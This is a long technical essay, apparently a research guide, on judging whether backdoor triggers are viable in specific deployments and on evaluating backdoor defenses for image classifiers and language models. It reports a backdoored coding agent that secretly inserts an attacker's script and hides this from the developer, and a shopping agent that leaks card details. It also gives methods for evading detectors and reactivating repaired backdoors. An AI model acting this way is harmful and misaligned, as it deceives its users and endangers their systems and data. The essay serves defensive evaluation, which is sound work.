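The most serious argument for a fixed definition is that, without one, a developer could choose a scenario that excludes the triggers its defense misses, then report that no usable trigger remains. For example, a developer whose defense misses sunglasses could describe the product as an upload service, and one whose defense misses pixel noise could describe it as a camera at a door.

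A definition based on distance carries the same danger, because the developer could choose a measure and a limit that leave out the triggers the defense misses. In either case, it helps if someone other than the developer makes the choice before the tests begin. An advantage of describing the deployment is that outsiders can compare the description with the actual product. If the developer says that a system accepts only uploaded files, outsiders can check whether it also has a camera, but they have nothing to check a choice of ε₁ = 0.1 against.

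## Writing a viability test for a stated deployment

An evaluator can make the deployment part of the definition by writing down a scenario and judging each trigger within it.

The scenario has to state seven things:

- the changes that the attacker can cause in the input, which may be none if ordinary users supply the trigger
- the processing that an input goes through before it reaches the model
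- the ordinary traffic over a set period, such as a month
- b, the number of accidental activations that the attacker can tolerate in that period
- k, the number of successes that the attacker needs in it
- the costs of the attack
- the payoff of the attacker's best alternative.

A trigger is viable in the scenario if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. The attacker can make the trigger appear in the input or the scene, or ordinary users supply it.
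2. The expected number of successes (attempts times the end-to-end success rate) is at least k.
3. The expected number of accidental activations is at most b.
4. The attack pays, and pays better than the best alternative. If the backdoor is already in the model, the evaluator leaves out the cost of planting it.

This combined test is new, and no standards body has adopted it, but most of its parts come from earlier work. The first condition extends Gilmer and colleagues' action space to triggers that other people supply. Li, Zhai and colleagues measured success after processing in their 2020 experiments. The number k reflects what Fogel and colleagues call prevalence. The fourth condition follows another argument by Gilmer and colleagues, who point out that knocking over a stop sign is easier than altering it subtly and requires no knowledge of machine learning. The new parts are the two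 numerical limits and the rule that a trigger must meet every condition.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* supports the third condition, since it lists keeping accidental activations rare as one of the attacker's aims. It also defines the trigger as a condition on the whole system, which includes the current input, the surroundings (such as retrieved documents), the stored memory, and the harness (the software that runs the agent). A scenario for an agent therefore has to describe the memory and the harness as well as the prompt.

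*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of input that can activate a backdoor by accident. Some contain a slight variation of the trigger, and others contain no trigger but still get a different answer because of the backdoor. An evaluator who searches the logs only for near matches to the trigger will miss the second kind.

The limits b and k are estimates of what an unknown attacker wants and will risk. An evaluator who is unsure should set b high and k low, because both choices make more triggers viable, and a defense then has to cover more of them.

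### Four triggers in four deployments

Four invented scenarios show how the test works. In each of them, the backdoor is already in the model.

- A public chatbot accepts typed requests and uploaded photos from anyone, and compresses the photos. The attacker is a user who wants answers that the chatbot normally refuses. Other ways of getting them rarely work.
- An email assistant reads the text of incoming mail, ignores attachments and drafts replies. The attacker sends emails and wants the replies to contain a link. The assistant ignores plain instructions to add one.
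- A face-recognition gate controls an unstaffed office entrance where people may wear glasses. The attacker wants to get in as one of the employees.
- A company runs a downloaded coding model on its own network, where the model sees only the developers' requests and the company's code. The attacker is an outsider who wants the model to add malicious code to web pages.

Almost nobody types the rare phrase by chance. The common phrase is an everyday request, such as asking the model to answer carefully or to make a program ready for release.

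| Trigger | Public chatbot | Email assistant | Office gate | Self-hosted coding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare phrase | Viable | Viable | Not viable: no text input | Not viable: nobody supplies it |
| Common request phrase | Not viable: too many accidents | Not viable: too many accidents | Not viable: no text input | Viable |
| Sunglasses | Not viable: too many accidents | Not viable: no image input | Viable | Not viable: no image input |
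| Faint noise over a whole image | Viable if it survives compression | Not viable: no image input | Not viable: the attacker can't produce it | Not viable: no image input |

Fogel and colleagues provide some evidence that a common phrase can work as a trigger in a coding model. They put a backdoored chat template into an open coding model and ran it in OpenHands, a platform for software agents. When a developer used an ordinary phrase about preparing an app for release, the agent did the work and also inserted a link to the attacker's script. It did this in all five trials and didn't mention the script when it explained its work to the developer. In five trials without the phrase, it didn't insert the link.

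With five successes in five attempts, the true success rate could still be as low as about 48%, but that would be enough for an attacker who needs only a few infected pages. The rate also depends on the model. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, the same kind of backdoor succeeded 61% and 69% of the time with two models but only 19% with a third. An evaluator should measure the rate on the model in use.

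Changing one detail of the scenario would change some of these verdicts. For example, if the coding model also read public software packages, the attacker could put the rare phrase in one of them, and the phrase might become a viable trigger.

If the company replaced the gate with remote face verification, in which people photograph themselves with their own phones, an attacker might be able to deliver the noise. The attacker would bypass the phone's camera and feed in an altered image, which is called an injection attack. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, certifies such products under its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), which require vendors to document their protection against injection and a laboratory to check the documents. The rules do not yet require penetration testing, in which testers attempt the attack themselves, though future drafts may add it. A certificate is therefore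 a reason to lower the estimated delivery rate, but not to set it to zero.

### Two reversals with numbers

The rare phrase is viable only in the chatbot, and the common phrase only in the coding model. The figures below are all assumed, because there seems to be no good public data on how often people use such phrases.

The chatbot receives 10 million ordinary requests a month. One in 10 million contains the rare phrase, and 1% contain the common one. One request in 1,000 asks for something the chatbot should refuse. The attacker sends 100 such requests and needs the chatbot to answer 50 of them. The coding model receives 20,000 requests a month, the same proportions of which contain each phrase, and the attacker needs 20 infected pages. Every coding request with either phrase asks for a web page, and every developer is an intended victim, so none of the coding model's activations are accidental.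 Either phrase activates the backdoor 90% of the time, and the attacker can tolerate 10 accidental activations a month.

| Phrase and deployment | Successes | Needed | Accidental activations | Tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare phrase, chatbot | 90 | 50 | 0.001 | 10 |
| Common phrase, chatbot | 90 | 50 | 90 | 10 |
| Rare phrase, coding model | 0.002 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Common phrase, coding model | 180 | 20 | 0 | 10 |

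The chatbot receives 100,000 ordinary requests that contain the common phrase. About 100 ask for something forbidden, and the chatbot answers 90 of those. The attacker gets 90 forbidden answers with either phrase, but only the common one also gives forbidden answers to 90 other people. The attacker can't type anything into the coding model, so success there depends on how often the developers use the phrase.

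Whether the common phrase is viable in the chatbot depends heavily on b. If nobody were likely to notice or report the forbidden answers, the attacker might tolerate 100 accidents, and the common phrase would be viable too.

The ranking of sunglasses and noise as triggers also reverses between the gate and the chatbot. These figures are again assumed. At the gate, the attacker makes five attempts in a month and needs to get in once. The attacker's sunglasses work 80% of the time. Employees pass the gate 2,000 times a month and wear sunglasses on 2% of those passes, and their sunglasses activate the backdoor 20% of the time. For the chatbot, two million ordinary requests include a photo. Sunglasses appear in 5% of these photos and activate the backdoor in 20% of those cases. The attacker's own sunglasses work in 90% of uploaded photos. The noise survives compression in 60% of photos, and when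 it survives, it works 99% of the time.

| Trigger and deployment | Successes | Needed | Accidental activations | Tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses, gate | 4 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Noise, gate | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Sunglasses, chatbot | 90 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Noise, chatbot | 59 | 50 | 0 | 10 |

Both viable triggers pass narrowly. If the noise survived in only half the photos, the attacker would get about 49.5 answers, just short of 50. If every pair of sunglasses set off the backdoor, as happened when Wenger and colleagues trained models without eyeglass wearers, it would activate by accident 40 times a month at the gate, too many for the sunglasses to be viable.

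The rules at the gate matter as much as the model. The UK border guidance *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)* lists failing to remove glasses as a common reason passengers can't use the automatic gates and have to see an officer. If such a rule lets only 5% of people through with their sunglasses on, the attacker's expected successes fall from 4 to 0.2, and the trigger fails the second condition even though the model hasn't changed.

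A guard can also make sunglasses fail the fourth condition. Gilmer and colleagues consider a checkpoint where an attacker has to pass as a particular person and a guard may compare the visitor with the photo the system matched. They argue that the attacker would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which could fool both the guard and the camera.

### Attack potential and environmental scores

Security evaluators already judge ordinary software flaws by how much effort an attack takes and where the product runs. Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. Under its manual, *CEM:2022*, evaluators score an attack on five factors: the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity for access, and equipment it requires. They add these scores to get the attack potential.

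The manual doesn't rate backdoor triggers, but the sunglasses at the office gate can serve as an example. The point values below come from the manual, but the level chosen for each factor is an assumption.

| Factor | Planting the backdoor and using it | Using a backdoor already in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to two months: 7 | Up to one day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
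| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 17 | 1 |

A total of 17 is in the "moderate" band (14 to 19). A product with such a weakness can still pass at the lowest three of the manual's five testing levels. A total of 1 is in the lowest band, and a successful attack with that total makes the product fail at every level. The result therefore depends on whether the evaluator assumes that the backdoor is already present.

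Someone assessing a clean training process has good reason to consider how much effort it would take to plant a backdoor. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), a survey of people who work with AI, found that access to training data is often restricted in practice and that backdoor research assumes attackers can alter an unrealistically large share of that data. Someone testing a suspect model should use the second column.

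Opportunity can also be rated "none", which has no point value and means that something in the product's surroundings rules out the attack, however low the other scores are. The manual's example is an attack that needs two weeks of undetected access to a machine that guards regularly check. This rating works like the first condition of the viability test, and the noise at the office gate would receive it.

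The manual also has evaluators report residual vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that only a stronger attacker could exploit. Backdoor evaluators could similarly record each trigger they rule out and the condition it failed. If the company later connects the model to an upload form, the evaluators will then know which verdicts to reconsider.

The five factors leave out accidental activations and any comparison with an easier route to the same goal. The manual also describes its point values as "not mathematically proven" and says they may need adjusting for the technology, so a total of 17 is not a precise measurement.

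The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates the severity of each software flaw from 0 to 10. The vendor sets a base score for a reasonable worst case, and the organization using the product can adjust it with environmental metrics. FIRST, the non-profit that owns the standard, says in its specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, that these metrics cover what is "relevant and unique" to one user's environment, such as its security controls and the importance of the system.

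FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* rescores the same flaw for several installations. The flaw gives an attacker complete control of a network device, and its base score is 9.3. Behind a firewall that blocks remote access, the score is 8.7, and it falls to 7.7 if another system also detects and blocks this particular attack. If people can reach the device only from its own console, the score is 8.6.

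CVSS is a useful precedent for judging the same weakness separately in each installation, but its arithmetic doesn't suit a viability test. Removing remote access lowers a CVSS score by less than one point, whereas a trigger with no delivery channel is useless to the attacker, however well it does on other criteria.

FIRST also recommends that organizations check that a protection works before lowering a score because of it, and suggests that they document the change and perhaps have management approve it. The same steps would make it harder for a developer to choose a convenient scenario.

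### When nobody knows the deployment

A developer who releases a model's weights openly can't know where people will run it. Software vendors have the same problem, which is why, according to FIRST, they typically publish only base scores. NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, likewise leaves environmental scores to users.

For an open model, an evaluator can state several scenarios and report a verdict for each:

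1. List every kind of input the model accepts, such as typed text, retrieved documents, uploaded images and live video.
2. Write at least one realistic scenario for each kind, with b set high and k set low.
3. Specify the whole package for each test, including the weights, the chat template, the numerical precision and the processor.
4. Report a separate verdict for each scenario, and name the likely deployments that no scenario covers.

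The evaluator shouldn't average the verdicts. Suppose 100,000 organizations run the model and 2% of them let it read email from outsiders. A trigger that works only at those organizations is useless at the other 98%, but an attacker still has 2,000 to choose from.

The scenarios don't have to include every imaginable attacker. A CVSS base score reflects a reasonable worst case, and an evaluator could similarly leave out an attacker who already controls the software between the camera and the model. But the evaluator should still test the faint noise, since someone may use the model for uploaded files. Under a similar rule in Common Criteria, evaluators can't rely on guards to rule out an attack if they don't know the product's physical surroundings or if attackers can reach it over a network.

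Specifying the package matters because people other than the developer often repackage open models, and a test of the original release doesn't cover a chat template that someone else added later. Fogel and colleagues report that in April 2026 Hugging Face had about 180,000 repositories of models in one popular format, with 3,130 different chat templates.

The evaluator should choose which parts of the package to vary based on the kind of backdoor. The template backdoor worked about equally well in four programs for running models, so testing it in one of them is probably enough. Möller and colleagues built backdoors that need a particular processor, so a test on a different one could miss them.

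The scenarios should also cover different kinds of users. Besides the coding agent, Fogel and colleagues attacked an online shopping agent, using words from checkout forms as the trigger. The agent sent the buyer's card details to the attacker in all four trials that reached the checkout, and in none of the three that didn't. An evaluator who wrote scenarios only for software developers would not have found this trigger.

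### When a larger set covers a smaller one

One result can cover several scenarios. A defense that stops every trigger in a set also stops every trigger in any subset of it. For example, a defense that stops every change of up to 0.1 per pixel also stops every change of up to 0.03. This requires the model, the defense and the processing to be the same in both cases, and "stops" to have the same meaning, such as keeping each trigger's success rate below 5%.

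This reasoning fails for averages. Suppose a defense stops 990 of 1,000 triggers, and an attacker at the gate can use only 10 of the 1,000. Those 10 could be exactly the ones the defense missed, in which case it would stop 99% of the larger set but none of the triggers usable at the gate.

It also fails if the evaluator has only searched the larger set and found nothing. Gilmer and colleagues describe papers on adversarial examples that report better results against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. Those results can't be right, because the stronger attacker could do what the weaker one did. Gilmer and colleagues call this hardness inversion and treat it as a sign that the tests were incomplete, for instance because the search for attacks got stuck. Similarly, a scan of all small pixel changes may miss a working trigger that a tester then finds among them by hand.

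Giving the attacker more powers can make a trigger stop being viable, because it can improve the alternatives to the backdoor. Someone who gains a copy of the chatbot's model might compute an adversarial pattern that works without the backdoor. The noise trigger could then fail the fourth condition, even though the attacker can still use it. An evaluator who wants one set of triggers to cover many deployments should therefore drop the fourth condition. Allowing more changes to the input, raising b or lowering k can then add triggers to the set but never remove them.

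Deployments can't be ranked by processing or traffic from hardest to easiest for the attacker. Lighter processing doesn't always help the attacker, since Lin and colleagues found that a faded trigger escaped detectors that caught the full-strength one. More traffic gives a trigger supplied by ordinary users more chances to succeed, but it also causes more accidental activations. If two deployments differ in processing or traffic, the evaluator has to test both.

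## Testing defenses against triggers an attacker could use

An evaluator judging a published defense needs to know which triggers its developers tested it on. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers usually use a few simple patterns added to small images.

The researchers read 183 papers on backdoor defenses and recorded the datasets, models, attacks and measures in each. All but two appeared at nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. The other two describe older defenses often used for comparison.

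| What the papers did | Share of the 183 |
|---|---|
| Tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 | Over 73% |
| Tested on ImageNet-1K (over a million photographs in 1,000 categories) | About 20% |
| Considered an attacker who knows about the defense and adapts to it | About 58% |
| Reported how long the defense takes to run | About 5% |
| Measured how stealthy the attacks were | About 5% |

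The 58% figure for adaptive attackers is hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, which says that researchers almost never test defenses against them. Some papers may discuss such an attacker without seriously testing against one. Even so, more than 40% didn't consider one at all.

Most of the tests used visible triggers, such as the pasted square from *BadNets*, and none of the five most common attacks is newer than 2021. Abad, Krček and colleagues want more tests with triggers that people can't see, because a sophisticated attacker would prefer them. This is good advice for a service that accepts uploaded files, but not for a door with a camera, where the attacker needs a visible object. The review did not record whether the papers explained how an attacker would deliver the trigger, so we can't tell from it how many of the 183 defenses were tested against a trigger that an attacker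 could use in at least one deployment.

### What 3,000 new experiments found

Abad, Krček and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments on about 15 of the defenses. They used five attacks, four types of model and three datasets (MNIST, ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100, which has small photos in 100 categories).

Defenses that worked on one dataset did not reliably work on another. On MNIST, the defenses NAD and PDB reduced the attack success rate to between 10% and 18% and kept clean accuracy above 90%, but neither was usable on ImageNet-1K. Only Metasift worked there, with an attack success rate of at most 1% and clean accuracy of 66% to 80%. On CIFAR-100, however, Metasift left the models with only about 12% clean accuracy.

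Some defenses also failed against easy triggers. One that filters training data left the *BadNets* square working 94% of the time on CIFAR-100. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a defense tested on sophisticated triggers will stop a plain sticker.

Other defenses damaged models that had no backdoor. Clean CIFAR-100 models averaged about 40% accuracy after a defense called I-BAU, compared with 82% after a gentler one. A company that repairs every model it downloads with such a defense, as a precaution, would mostly be reducing the accuracy of clean models.

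When the researchers repeated one experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defenses, so a single run can make a defense look much better or worse than it is. They used every defense with its default settings and say that tuning might have improved some results. The experiments are therefore a weak basis for ranking the defenses, but they give a realistic picture of how a defense performs when someone downloads it and runs it without tuning it.

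### How trigger inversion works

Some defenses look for the trigger itself. Trigger inversion starts with a suspect model and some clean inputs, and searches for a pattern that pushes the inputs toward one answer. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, give the formula for a text classifier M. For each possible target label, the defender looks for the string t that minimizes

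L(t) = average of −log P(M(x ⊕ t) = target)

over clean inputs x that belong to other labels, where x ⊕ t is the input with t attached. If a string raises the probability of the target label to 90%, that input adds about 0.1 to the average. If the probability stays at 1%, it adds about 4.6. The defender repeats the search for every label and becomes suspicious if a string brings the average close to zero for one of them.

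For images, a search without further limits would usually find something, because a large enough change can push any picture toward any label. Defenders therefore add a penalty for size. The face-recognition method in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* minimizes

average of −log P(f(x + v) = target) + λ₁ × TV(v) + λ₂ × ‖v‖₁

Here v is the pattern added to the picture, ‖v‖₁ is the total amount it changes the pixels, and TV(v) is larger for patterns with many edges. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two penalties.

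The penalty can favor a small trigger over one that works better. Suppose a bandana changes 2,000 pixels by 0.5 each, and a small patch changes 9 pixels by 1 each. The first term is 0.01 for the bandana and 0.05 for the patch, so the bandana works slightly better. With λ₂ at 0.001 and no penalty for edges, the bandana scores 1.01 and the patch 0.059. The search will return the patch because its score is lower, even if a bandana is the only thing an attacker could wear past the camera. This may partly explain why Neural Cleanse, which uses a similar penalty, missed every bandana backdoor in Wenger and colleagues' tests.

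Searches for text triggers have similar limits, usually on length or vocabulary. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compares several methods on a one-token trigger, "mb", and a three-token one, "Tell me seriously". PICCOLO could not be tested on "mb" because the token was not on its list. Some of the other methods recovered "mb" from certain models, but they trailed the paper's own method by much more on the longer phrase.

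When a search finds no trigger, that is evidence only about the patterns the search could have returned. A search for short strings can't return a topic or a writing style, although both can be viable triggers for an email assistant.

### When the same trigger becomes harder to find

Even a trigger within these limits can escape detection. Yan and colleagues planted backdoors in a text classifier using three kinds of trigger (a rare word, a sentence and an unusual sentence structure) and varied how intensively the model trained on the poisoned examples. They then ran three detectors, two of which use trigger inversion. These detectors had caught 69% to 81% of the models in a standard set of backdoored models.

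In 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector, both unusually light and unusually heavy training made the backdoor harder to detect than ordinary training did. In one case, the accuracy of a detector that examines a model's weights fell from 100% to zero.

Yan and colleagues attribute the failures of trigger inversion to how the loss L changes near the true trigger. After light training, the loss was still fairly high at the trigger, so even a search that reached it might not identify it. After heavy training, only the exact trigger worked well, and nearby strings gave almost no guidance for the search.

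The lightly trained backdoors still worked about 70% of the time, which is enough for an attacker who needs only a few successes. Testing many triggers is therefore not enough if the evaluator plants them all the same way.

Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023) explain in *BELT* that a backdoor that tolerates changes to its trigger also responds to many approximate triggers, which defenders can find, while one that responds only to the exact trigger may fail if the trigger is slightly disturbed. An attacker whose trigger has to work through a camera therefore probably can't make the backdoor very exact.

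### Recovering triggers from language models

Searching every possible string is impractical for a large language model, which may have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft narrowed the search by getting the model to reveal its own training data. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and collects 510 continuations under different settings. Backdoored models often respond with poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
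2. It finds pieces of text that recur in these continuations.
3. It cuts the pieces into candidates of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, scores each one, and keeps the best ten.
4. It puts each of the ten in front of ordinary questions and checks whether the model's behavior changes sharply.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger, averaged over several prompts:

L(x) = γ × L_attention + δ × L_entropy + ζ × L_divergence

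The first term is low if the model processes the candidate x almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The second is low if the candidate makes the model's output very predictable, and the third is low if the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the balance between the terms, and a lower total makes the candidate more suspicious.

The researchers tested 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of them. In the other five, the scanner lost the trigger in its second or third step. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true rate could be as high as about 21%. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code when triggered.

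In one of those five, the recovered string looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. This is reason enough to distrust the model, even if no attacker could deliver the string.

A company can't judge whether its own deployment is in danger from a recovered string alone. In a small Gemma model, the full trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, but a single vertical bar was enough to activate the backdoor. People type that character whenever they write a table or certain kinds of code. In a busy coding assistant, ordinary use would soon expose the backdoor, so an attacker who wanted to keep it secret couldn't use it there. In a system where users only choose from a menu, neither the bar nor the full trigger would reach the model.

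The scanner takes its candidate triggers from text that the model leaks, so it tends to find strings close to what the attacker trained on. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed it mainly for fixed phrases, and note that an attacker could train the backdoor to ignore strings that nearly match the trigger. Microsoft adds that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and should be one of several protections.

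### Searching only objects that a person could wear

A defender who knows the deployment can use that knowledge when searching for triggers. Raj, Pal and Arora did this for face recognition in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers* (presented at a conference in 2021, posted online in 2025). They first used trigger inversion to find a pattern, which usually didn't look like anything a person could wear. Then they compared the pattern with pictures of 50 real accessories: sunglasses, hats, fake moustaches, masks and bow ties in various colors. For each accessory, they found the position and size that best matched the pattern, pasted it onto test faces at that position and size, and counted how often the model gave the target's name.

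They tested this on 50 models, each with a different accessory as its trigger. The search used similar accessories but never the attacker's exact ones. They compared it with a brute-force search that pasted every accessory at many positions and sizes. Top-5 accuracy is the share of models whose five best candidates included an object of the right type and color.

| Test | Guided search | Brute force |
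|---|---|---|
| One object, 50 candidates | 74% | 56% |
| One object, 151 candidates | 68% | 38% |
| Two objects needed together | 20% | 0% |

The guided search had a larger advantage when there were more candidates, because the raw pattern directed it to likely ones. The 20% for pairs understates the search's value to a defender, because the pairs it returned activated the backdoor 89% of the time on average, even though most were not the attacker's own. In 92% of the models, the search also found a single accessory that activated the backdoor more than 80% of the time.

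The method was a poor test for tampering, because it flagged half of the clean models Raj and colleagues tried it on. They suggest that it had found unintended backdoors, which is possible, since many clean models respond too strongly to some pattern. A model wrongly flagged for tampering could therefore still be unsafe to use at the door. But they added all the objects digitally, so someone would have to wear the hat in front of the camera to find out whether it works there.

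The list of accessories also limits the search. It contains no tattoos or stickers, both of which worked well in Wenger and colleagues' experiments. But an outsider can easily compare a list of objects, unlike a penalty on size, with what people can wear at that door.

### Triggers that still work after a repair

Developers also judge what remains after a defense, often by testing the planted trigger again. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) edit a language model's weights to remove a backdoor whose trigger the defender already knows. Averaged over six attacks, the edit reduced the trigger's success rate from 99.5% to 1.7% in a Gemma model and from 99.1% to 5.0% in a Qwen model. For one attack on the Qwen model, the trigger still worked 15.5% of the time after the edit.

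These figures don't say whether another trigger would work better. Abad, Franch and colleagues examined this question in image classifiers. They measured the model's internal activity on clean pictures and on pictures with the planted trigger, and took the difference between the two averages as the "backdoor direction", d. Then they searched for a small change to each picture that maximized

J(x) = log P(f(x) = target) + β × ⟨φ(x), d⟩

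The first term rewards the attacker's answer. In the second term, φ(x) is the model's internal activity on the altered picture, and the product is larger if that activity has moved in the backdoor direction. The number β sets the weight of the second term.

They ran the search on CIFAR-10 models after two published repair methods, BAN and NAD. Random guessing would give the target answer 10% of the time.

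| Planted trigger | Original after BAN | Alternative after BAN | Original after NAD | Alternative after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 12% | 81% | 9% | 63% |
| Slight warping | 9% | 82% | 10% | 68% |
| Faint picture blended in | 9% | 87% | 8% | 79% |
| Pattern that depends on the input | 21% | 74% | 10% | 85% |

The paper's introduction says that alternative triggers still succeed more than 90% of the time after a defense, but none of the figures for these two methods is that high.

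In another experiment, the researchers retrained backdoored models on correctly labeled pictures carrying alternative triggers, then searched for new ones. On CIFAR-10, the new patterns worked 95% to 99% of the time for three of the four kinds of backdoor, even when no pixel could change by more than about 3% of the brightness range. On slightly larger pictures with the same limit, they worked only 34% to 40% of the time for the white-square backdoor.

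### Checking the result against a clean model

A pattern computed to fool a particular model may be unrelated to a backdoor, because ordinary adversarial patterns also fool clean models. Abad, Franch and colleagues did not report running their search on clean models and showed only that the planted triggers have no effect on them. A standard adversarial search that ignored the backdoor direction also reached the target 97% to 99% of the time on three kinds of backdoored CIFAR-10 model, before any repair and with the same 3% limit.

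Abad, Franch and colleagues added the second term because a high success rate doesn't prove that a pattern uses the backdoor. The term pushes the model's internal activity in the backdoor direction, but the pattern might still have worked if nobody had planted a backdoor. Their figures could therefore reflect either a failed repair or an ordinary weakness.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They trained a program to generate small changes that would reactivate the backdoor in repaired models, but the changes also fooled a clean model. They then added a penalty for fooling a model with no working backdoor. Since a real attacker may not have a clean model, they substituted a model they had repaired by training it on the true trigger with correct labels.

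Another of their experiments gives better evidence that repairs leave some of the backdoor in the model. They briefly retrained repaired models on 1,000 pictures, a few of which carried the original trigger. The trigger's success rate returned to an average of about 82% in models repaired with one method and 85% in models repaired with another. Clean models given the same retraining did not learn the backdoor, and neither did models repaired with the true trigger.

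An attacker can't normally retrain a deployed model, so this does not make the trigger viable by itself. But the owner might do it unintentionally by updating the repaired model with data from the same poisoned source. If the deployment includes regular updates, the evaluator should test the model before and after an update.

### Who could make an alternative trigger

The search by Abad, Franch and colleagues requires the repaired model's weights, knowledge of the original trigger, and a new calculation for every picture. Whoever planted the backdoor knows the trigger but would have more trouble getting the weights, because a company that repairs a downloaded model usually doesn't share the repaired version.

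Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, show that an attacker may not need them. They looked for one small change to the original trigger that would work on many pictures, and considered three levels of access:

| What the attacker has | How the attacker finds the change |
|---|---|
| The repaired model's weights | Calculates it directly |
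| Only the ability to send pictures and see the model's scores | Tries many changes and keeps those that raise the target's score |
| Very few queries, or none | Applies known repair methods to other copies, and looks for a change that works on all of them |

The last row matters most for a model that an attacker has published, because the attacker already has the backdoored version to practice on. Keeping the repaired weights secret therefore gives some protection, but an evaluator shouldn't treat it as complete.

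In all three cases, the attacker still has to get a precisely altered picture to the model. Someone who uploads files can do this if the change survives compression. Abad, Franch and colleagues assume that a realistic trigger survives such processing, but they don't report testing whether their alternative triggers do.

### A remaining danger or a failure outside the scenario

An alternative trigger of this kind can therefore still endanger an upload service but fall outside the attack scenario for a door with a fixed camera. In the door's case, it shouldn't count against the repair.

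A pattern that really uses the backdoor is arguably worth taking seriously even at the door, because it shows that the planted behavior is still in the model, and someone might later find a wearable object that activates it. The evaluator should search for such objects, starting with ones similar to the planted trigger. If a thorough search finds none, the evaluator can accept the repair for that door and record that the model isn't safe to move to an upload service.

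Suppose an attacker planted a backdoor in a face-recognition model, with sunglasses as the trigger, and a developer then repaired the model. The table shows invented success rates for three patterns on the repaired model and on a clean model trained for the same task.

| Pattern | Repaired model | Clean model | Who could present it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's sunglasses | 3% | 1% | Anyone at the door, or anyone who uploads a photo |
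| Similar sunglasses in another color | 45% | 2% | Anyone at the door, or anyone who uploads a photo |
| Noise calculated for each photo | 85% | 83% | Only someone who uploads a photo and can study the model |

Testing a repair with only the attacker's own sunglasses is too narrow. The repair passes that test, but a visitor could buy sunglasses in another color and still get in almost half the time.

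A test that covers every pattern anyone can calculate is too broad. A repaired model fails it because of calculated noise, but so would almost any ordinary image classifier that never had a backdoor. The test therefore can't distinguish a good repair from a useless one, and developers have no reason to improve their repairs.

At the door, the repair fails when tested against what visitors can wear because of the second pair of sunglasses, so the developer knows what to fix. The sunglasses also count against the repair for the upload service. The noise is a danger to that service too, but the backdoor could account for only two of its 85 percentage points. The company needs protection against adversarial patterns, which a better repair wouldn't provide.

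An evaluator can check for both mistakes before testing the real defense. First, the evaluator runs the whole test on a clean model. If the clean model fails, either the test is too broad or the deployment has a weakness unrelated to the backdoor. Then the evaluator runs the test on a model with a deliberately poor repair, such as one retrained to ignore only the attacker's exact sunglasses. If that model passes, either the test is too narrow or the search for other triggers wasn't thorough enough.

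### What an evaluation should report

- The deployment scenario, who wrote it, and whether they finished it before the tests began.
- Every trigger tested, how the evaluator found it, and the limits of the search, such as the maximum size or length, the list of objects, and the computing time.
- Each trigger's success rate before the defense, after the defense and on a clean model, measured after the deployment's own processing.
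- How the evaluator planted the backdoors, including any changes in training intensity, and how much the results varied between repeated runs.
- What the simulated attacker knew about the defense, and how the attack changed in response.
- Clean accuracy and running time with and without the defense, including on models that have no backdoor.
- The triggers that the evaluator ruled out as not viable, with the reason for each and the change in deployment that would make it viable.
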